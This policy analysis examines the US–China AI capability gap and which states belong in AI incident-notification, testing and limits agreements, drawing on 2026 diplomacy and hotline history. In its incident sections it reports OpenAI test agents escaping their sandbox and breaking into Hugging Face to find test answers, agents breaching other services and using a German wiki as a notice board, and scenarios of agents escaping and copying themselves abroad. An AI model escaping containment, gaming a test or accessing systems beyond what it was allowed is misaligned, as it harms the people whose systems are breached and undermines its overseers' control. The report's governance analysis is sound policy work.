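# AI capability gaps between the United States, China and other countries, and which states international AI security rules need

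## What the AI capability gap is and what an incident agreement asks of states

The AI capability gap is the difference between what one country's best AI models can do and what another's can. The term mostly refers to the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the strongest models. Diplomats care about the gap because governments have begun negotiating over the dangers of these systems. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour endangers people or property and needs an urgent response. Which other states belong in such an arrangement depends on who can build dangerous systems, how soon others will be able to, and what the signatories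 promise.

### Models, chips and copying

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models do not hold this status for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index. A treaty that listed frontier models by name would therefore be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it.

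Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 660 years to do that, so developers run thousands of chips at once. Legislators have started to use this total to define frontier models. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all set thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's total. Training compute is only a rough marker of capability. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about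 a fifth of GPT-4's compute by Epoch AI's estimate, yet it scores 139 on the index, against 126 for the original GPT-4. The commentary recommends pairing any threshold with evidence of what a model can do, and reviewing it as algorithms improve.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company promised to make them available for download by 27 July. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot recall it. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that relying on built-in safeguards would be of little use, because anyone who has the parameters can remove those safeguards. However, a model of this size needs a lot of hardware to run.

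Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the American developer Anthropic attributed some 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation campaigns. One firm, MiniMax, accounted for roughly 13 million of them, mostly about programming.

Export controls are government limits on selling goods such as advanced AI chips abroad, and they can also cover renting chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that lease computing capacity to Chinese companies, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. So a control aimed at China also binds businesses in countries that build no frontier models.

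### Lag and catch-up time

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "six months behind". The lag is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which can be measured given good test scores. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and copying.

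METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a convenient unit of ability to use in an example. METR, an independent evaluator, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and works out each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may finish them much faster.

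Suppose the leader's best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the follower's best has one of 4 hours. Suppose too that the leader's horizon has been doubling every 4 months, roughly the pace that scaling01 gives for software engineering. The leader stood at 4 hours two doublings ago, so the lag is 8 months. The catch-up time depends on what the follower does next:

- If it also doubles every 4 months, it reaches 16 hours in 8 months, and catch-up time equals lag.
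- If a shortage of chips stretches its doubling time to 6 months, it needs 12 months.
- If copying shortens the doubling time to 3 months, it needs 6.

People often use the current lag to predict when China will reach today's American capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months ago, and tells readers to expect today's American dangers from China in about six months. That prediction holds only if Chinese developers advance from their current level to today's American level as fast as American developers did.

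Kimi K3 shows why a catch-up forecast must be read with its starting date in mind. scaling01 estimated the model's lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. It also forecast that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, after about 8.6 to 8.8 months on the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, or 11 months on the national trend. These figures are much larger than the lag partly because they are counted from April. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July, the remaining wait was between five and eight months, and on the faster trends it barely exceeded the lag.

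A lag that never changes can also hide a growing difference in ability. Carry the example forward, with both sides doubling every 4 months:

| | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 8 months |
| After 8 months | 64 hours | 16 hours | 48 hours | 8 months |
| After 16 months | 256 hours | 64 hours | 192 hours | 8 months |

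In general, if the leader's horizon is H, the doubling time is d and the lag is L, the follower's horizon is H × 2^(−L/d) and the difference is H × (1 − 2^(−L/d)). With L and d fixed, the term in brackets is constant (here three quarters), so the difference grows in proportion to H.

In the table, the follower keeps a quarter of the leader's horizon, but its share shrinks if progress speeds up. An 8-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of two when the doubling time is 8 months, and by a factor of four when it is 4 months. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* thezvi thought Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors but added that "the months are denser now".

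The gap in hours, which measures the difference in ability, matters more in a contest for military or commercial advantage. But some dangers arise once a model reaches a certain ability, such as breaking into a hospital's network unaided. For these, the gap in months is the better guide, because it indicates how long the world has before developers in a second country have a model that can do the same.

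As of December 2026, American developers lead, Chinese developers follow by some months, and everyone else is further back. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. In scaling01's judgement, Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored lower on Epoch AI's index than DeepSeek-R1, released almost four months earlier.

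### Three kinds of promise

Companies have already had to define what they mean by telling others about AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

Information sharing means that developers, researchers and governments continually exchange findings about weaknesses and threats with one another, before anything has gone wrong. They stop if they fear penalties or lost business. Incident reporting starts after an event, when a developer notifies an authority within a set period, usually because the law requires it. Receiving these reports does not give a government the means to act on them. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it under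 time pressure, with the affected developer's own staff in the lead.

The Forum designed its scheme for companies and their regulators. No regulator has authority over the United States and China, so the scheme needs some adapting to fit states. A notification agreement, in which states promise to warn each other of serious incidents, adds a step to incident reporting. After a developer tells its government, that government tells another. A testing agreement, in which states promise to share or align their methods for testing models before release, is closer to information sharing. A limits agreement, in which states promise to cap or halt some AI development and accept checks on compliance, has no counterpart in the Forum's scheme. None of these agreements obliges a state to help contain an incident abroad, so states that wanted a joint response would have to agree on it separately.

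A government can notify another only of AI incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to settle the threshold for notifying each other. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting, according to GCSP. But the two American rules are state laws, and the federal government would have to issue any warning to China.

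It is hard to define which incidents states should have to report. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A harmless intrusion would count under Triolo's definition but might not under Chan's. Some recent incidents have been borderline cases. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia. Governments also will not announce their own attacks, so notification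 can realistically cover only accidents, thefts and the acts of people whom the state does not control.

A state that reports an incident reveals that something went wrong, which systems are at risk, and enough technical detail for the other side to defend itself. The detail can give away what an unreleased model can do, or a weakness that a rival could exploit, and Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information. The state gives up the option of keeping quiet but keeps its models, chips and timetable, which makes notification the least demanding of the three promises.

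Testing requires a state to know about models before the public does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release; the order rejects mandatory licensing. Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3, as thezvi notes, and was not required to. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined it after release, which did not require China to sign an agreement. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it or a government compels the developer to.

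Sharing test methods reveals less than sharing results, although some tests, particularly those for biological weapons, may be too sensitive to share. Anthropic invited METR to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's reason, which was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival government would get less from an American company than an evaluator the company had chosen itself. Besides giving up some secrecy, a signatory accepts a delay of some weeks before each release and loses some freedom to set its own standards. Development need not slow down, since a developer can train the next model while testers examine the last.

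To keep a promise to cap AI development, a state must know how much compute its developers have and how they use it, including for work that never leads to a public product. ChinaTalk identifies two things a government could restrict: compute itself, and the use of AI to automate AI research. Inspectors can in principle find data centers and count the chips in them. Automated research would be much harder for outsiders to identify, because it is software running on a company's own machines and can resemble ordinary work. Checking either limit would require a signatory to open its most closely guarded sites and records to foreign inspectors.

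It would also give up some of the capability itself, with whatever commercial and military value that has. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or unrestrained Chinese projects will pull ahead. The lead in this argument has to be a catch-up time, because the worry is how soon a state outside the agreement would pass the members' cap. ChinaTalk's analysis disputes the premise, arguing that followers learn so much from the leader that they would slow down too.

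A state may therefore be essential to one agreement and matter little to another. A notification agreement fails if a dangerous incident can begin in a country that has not promised to warn anyone. A testing agreement fails if developers can release untested models from outside it, and an agreement on limits fails if a non-member can build or host what the members have agreed not to. The question for each kind of agreement is which states' absence would make it fail.

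## The view that the United States and China should sign first

An AI security agreement may be workable with only two signatories, the United States and China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has worked out in some detail how the two could begin alone, with a notification agreement. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh argue for leaving other countries out at first because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because having few parties makes coordination easier and limits the number of competing political agendas.

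AI emergencies are likely to start with American or Chinese models, because companies in those two countries build nearly all the models that could cause one. Elmgren and Koh consider three kinds of emergency: an autonomous system malfunctions, a non-state group steals a frontier model's parameters and spreads them, or a compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. The American and Chinese governments are also military rivals, so either could mistake the other's accident for an attack. That danger would justify a direct line between them even if a dozen other countries had frontier models.

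Coordination quickly becomes harder as more states join. Two states have one relationship to manage, while five have ten, and a quarrel in any of them can hold up a text that everyone has to approve. Adding states to a warning channel would also mean that more governments receive each warning, which can expose a weakness in an unreleased model.

Elmgren and Koh expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. They answer that neither government will use the channel as a bargaining chip if both think they need it, and they see some signs that both do. The Trump administration issued an executive order on oversight of frontier models, apparently in response to Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and President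 Xi Jinping has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern.

President Trump shares the premise that only two countries count. He told Fox News in May 2026 that AI was "mostly the two of us", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he again portrayed the two as the only leading players and suggested that they could set safeguards together. But he added that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". The belief that only two countries count can therefore make the race look worth winning, as well as making a two-party agreement look sufficient.

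### How the IAPS channel would work

The two governments already have a Beijing–Washington hotline and a Defense Telephone Link for military matters. Elmgren and Koh think neither suits AI. A call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice. The officials who answer lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI failure is, and the two sides have no shared definitions or procedures.

The channel that Elmgren and Koh propose would carry warnings of sudden AI incidents that call for a large-scale response. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. It would exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. It would also exclude clearly hostile acts attributed to a state, which the governments would handle through other mechanisms. Officials would not use the channel to assign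 blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI governance.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and enters the computers of a Chinese power company. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts which systems it had reached, how it got in and how to recognise it, without having to say who was at fault. Notification would be voluntary, so they would break no promise by saying nothing. The channel would not cover an agent sent by American spies.

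A voluntary channel can easily fall into disuse, so Elmgren and Koh want officials to exchange information regularly, even when nothing is wrong. They also want both governments to recognise the channel formally, with provisions for renewing it. Three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it operates. The scheme draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions, but Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a regulatory duty.

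Elmgren and Koh would put civilians in charge because, they argue, a political shock is more likely to disrupt contact between armed forces than between civilians. In one version, the State Department leads for the United States, with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which already has agreements to evaluate major American developers' models before release. The State Department also runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI equivalent could have a deputy from CAISI. China's Foreign Ministry would be the State Department's counterpart, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. They also consider letting the CAC lead, because the Foreign Ministry lacks technical expertise.

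A later IAPS plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing body that would handle notification among other tasks. The two governments would meet regularly to agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups, introduced in phases, that include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Some subgroups would deal with military matters, so this plan is less strictly civilian than the first.

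Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. Under that agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea and in the air, much as the American and Soviet navies did under their Incidents at Sea agreement. Godek and Elmgren conclude from the precedents that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit.

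Neither plan would exclude other countries permanently. Elmgren and Koh want a design that can accommodate broader participation "as conditions allow", but they do not name the conditions. The first two members would decide when to admit a third.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs, the White House had made no formal announcement by then. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Trump was more doubtful and said it was hard to put on guardrails while competing. American and Chinese officials had held one earlier dialogue on AI, in May 2024, which produced no joint statement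 or specific project.

The new dialogue first met in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the meeting was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the meeting, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

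Xi's visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account within about a day of its end. The Chinese one is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) carries its wording. They nearly match:

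| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

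In the American text, the two leaders also agree to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected "the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Neither text defines an incident, names an agency to run the channel or sets a deadline for giving a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a warning and what each side would tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological capabilities to non-state actors as possible topics. The governments would still have to turn these topics into a threshold for giving a warning.

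Some press accounts overstate what the documents contain. The published AI provisions include no commitment to keep AI development under human control, but according to an automated question-and-answer box in Mint's article, the leaders agreed to this in September.

The governments also disagree about what should follow a two-party start. On 28 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry welcomed the dialogue but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in line with Trump's rejection of global regulation. Both governments can accept a two-party channel, but they are furthest apart on the wider participation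 that IAPS leaves for later.

Bessent gave his fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that a direct line would let each government warn the other when something went badly wrong. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would move the dialogue towards a testing agreement, although it would not oblige either side to adopt the other's practices. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

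Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both sides to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was an appeal covering far more than weapons, whereas Bessent described an agreement on military decisions.

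Bessent also varied his own wording, speaking once of "any military decisions" and once of "major military actions". An automatic air-defence system that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major military actions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The nearest precedent, which is narrower and firmer, dates from November 2024, when the White House announced that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

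It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin still described the meeting as set for that month. UDN also understood the September commitment as a promise to meet in the fourth quarter, which would allow a December meeting, but both governments' texts give November.

Some American specialists had expected little from the meeting. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

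### Which agencies would run the channel

The officials in charge of the talks have changed since 2024, when the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. China's side was then led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, supported by the CAC and three other agencies. In September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the dialogue as part of the trade consultations, according to UDN. The IAPS proposal would bring the diplomats back and pair them with technical agencies.

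Running the talks through trade officials has some advantages, since Bessent and He already meet regularly and are senior enough to settle matters that a technical agency could not. But their trade staffs are not an obvious place to send an urgent warning about a runaway AI agent. CAISI is the American government's main contact with frontier developers, and the CAC oversees security assessments of Chinese models before release. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff.

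The trade setting also exposes the channel to the bargaining that Elmgren and Koh fear. Chinese officials used the 2024 AI talks to object to American controls on chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened those controls again, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both protested. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If the truce collapses, the AI channel could easily collapse too, because it belongs to the same negotiations.

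Elmgren and Koh accept that pairs of host agencies other than their own choice are possible, and that the best pair depends on the form of the wider dialogue. Godek and Elmgren's plan deals with the spread of responsibilities by giving each subgroup its own lead agencies, under the coordinating group. That works well for planning, but in an emergency someone still has to decide which office calls which, and the most serious cases would have to go above both offices. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders themselves.

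### Calls that went unanswered

The history of existing hotlines is the best evidence against relying on a new one. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island. Both times, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh. They say China also left the defence link dormant during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. China never formally suspended the link, but in 2022 it cancelled several related military dialogues, which made the link unusable in practice.

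Elmgren and Koh draw on this record to support their design, which would exclude hostile acts by states, keep the staff in regular contact and leave out the armed forces. Excluding hostile acts by states makes some sense, because in 1999 and 2001 the United States and China were in dispute with each other, and refusing to talk was a way to show anger. When a criminal group has stolen a model, or an agent has escaped from its developer, both governments are at risk and have less to gain from refusing to talk.

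The victim of an AI attack may not know at first who is behind it. An escaped agent and an intelligence operation can look the same from inside the damaged network, and a government that suspects an operation may not believe a call describing an accident. The proposed exclusion applies only to clear cases, so the channel would still cover doubtful ones, where a warning could do most to prevent retaliation. Regular contact may help, since officials are more likely to believe people they have dealt with before.

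Civilian control seems to offer weaker protection against suspension. In August 2022 China suspended civilian talks with the United States on climate change. It also cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren use as their model. China could have suspended an AI channel run by diplomats too.

The maritime talks have since resumed and have recently been steady. Chinese and US officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai meeting went ahead two days after the new chip controls. So these talks can continue through an ordinary trade dispute, but there has been no recent crisis on the scale of 1999, 2001 or 2022 to test them.

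### Warnings that governments cannot yet give

A fast channel between governments is of little use if neither learns of incidents in time. New York gives companies 72 hours to report to the state, so a company could comply and the federal government might still hear nothing for three days. That is longer than the 48 hours that make the defence link too slow. Triolo's view that domestic reporting rules must come first implies that the channel is premature.

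Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that poor information could cause confusion. They reply that building the channel will also take time, and that AI risks are growing too fast for governments to finish one task before starting the other. This is persuasive for much of the work, since officials can draft definitions, choose staff and practise with the equipment before any reporting law is in force. The channel could also carry warnings in the meantime about incidents that become known by other means.

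But the reply does not cover how each government should interpret silence. If American officials see strange activity in a power grid and hear nothing from China, there may have been no Chinese incident, the Chinese government may be hiding one, or a Chinese company may not have told its government. If the channel has worked well in the past, officials could overestimate the chance that there was no incident. Godek and Elmgren's proposal that the two sides regularly share information about their domestic rules would help, because each would then know how much the other government was likely to have heard.

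## The view that more states have to sign

An AI channel between only the United States and China would leave every other government to hear of an incident from the companies involved or from the news. People who want more signatories give several reasons, and each would bring in different states. An incident can harm people in any country, and their government needs the warning. A few states control something AI developers depend on, such as chip factories, data centres or a large market. And if an agreement limits AI development, any state outside it could host work the members have banned.

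### Who heard about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face noticed it the following week and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and that one of them was unreleased. It later added that they had got into accounts on four other online services, which it did not name.

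Other governments learned of the attack in different ways. Thailand's cyber agency reported it on 21 July, and ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) draws on the victim's public notice. The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had heard from OpenAI directly, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that EU law required the incident to be reported. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

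The US–China channel did not exist yet. If it had, it would have informed only one foreign government, China's, of the accident. The developer and the main victim were both American companies, but China had some stake because Chinese developers distribute open-weight models through Hugging Face. Every other country whose companies download models there also had a stake. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model, but if they had, the damage could have spread to users around the world. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said "We got lucky this time," according to The Next Web.

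Even China might not have been told, because the American proposal covered threats to national security, and stolen test answers may not qualify. The American government might also have had no report to pass on. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of these conditions, and the higher risk of catastrophe looks hardest to show.

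*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The EU therefore had a stronger legal claim to be told about an American accident than any American authority did, and it may be more useful in a notification agreement for giving warnings than for receiving them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to share information about incidents, and they note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share it with countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

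Other states probably lost little in this case by having no channel of their own, because Hugging Face published what it knew within about a week. But the public did not learn that the attack was an accident until five days later. A foreign government whose own network had been hit could have spent those days looking for a hostile state. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and OpenAI could have shortened such work for any victim by saying early on what its agents had been doing.

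A German case fits the argument better. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, as a notice board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI but declined to say when. A warning from Washington to Beijing would not have helped the site's owners. However, few governments would call this an emergency, so a channel with more members would have helped only if they had also agreed on a low threshold for using it.

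Nobody can predict which states the next incident will harm, so this argument supports letting any state sign up to receive warnings rather than delaying an agreement until particular states sign. A state that only receives warnings needs to promise little beyond keeping them confidential.

### States that control chips, data centres or markets

Other states matter because they could withhold parts of the AI chip supply chain. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, describes how few companies supply AI chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. High-bandwidth memory,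 which AI chips also need, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China is trying to replicate every step but is making slow progress.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are the main chip-supply states besides the United States. By stopping exports, they could hold back developers even in countries with which they have no AI agreement. The effect would be gradual, because chips already in a data centre remain useful until they wear out or become obsolete. Export bans are therefore valuable for a limits agreement, which has to last for years, but nearly useless for a notification agreement.

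China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would not accept it as an equal signatory, so the state with the most important chip factories may be unable to sign. An American promise to control chips that American companies design could cover much of TSMC's output without Taiwan's signature, but the people who run the factories would still have to cooperate.

Host states have more immediate power because their authorities can enter a data centre, count the chips or cut off the electricity, whoever owns the models running inside. If an agent escapes and copies itself to servers abroad, the host government may be the only one that can legally order those servers turned off. Host states also matter to a limits agreement because developers can rent computing power abroad, as Chinese companies already do elsewhere in Asia. The MIRI team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers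 of advanced chips join. It expects trade to persuade most of them, since they depend heavily on the United States, China or both.

The EU's power comes from its market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Companies can be fined wherever they have their headquarters. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color. In July, before it had these powers, it was still negotiating with Anthropic over the terms on which it could test the company's Mythos model.

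It is less clear whether the law covers accidents during testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The AI Office then demanded details from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed how far the Act applies. Hardwareluxx explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official replied that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch think the July incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

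Companies may also decide for themselves that an incident falls below the threshold, because the Act does not define precisely how serious an incident has to be to require a report. OpenAI sent no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, which may test the limits of its authority.

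The EU can use all these powers without signing anything with the United States or China, but signing would commit it to sharing what it learns and perhaps to accepting other countries' test results. Accepting those results under a testing agreement could help developers a lot, since they would otherwise have to satisfy several governments separately.

### States that could shelter banned work

The case for wide membership is strongest when the agreement limits AI development. MIRI researchers have drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that building one too early could lead to human extinction, so they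 want governments to prevent anyone from building one, possibly for decades.

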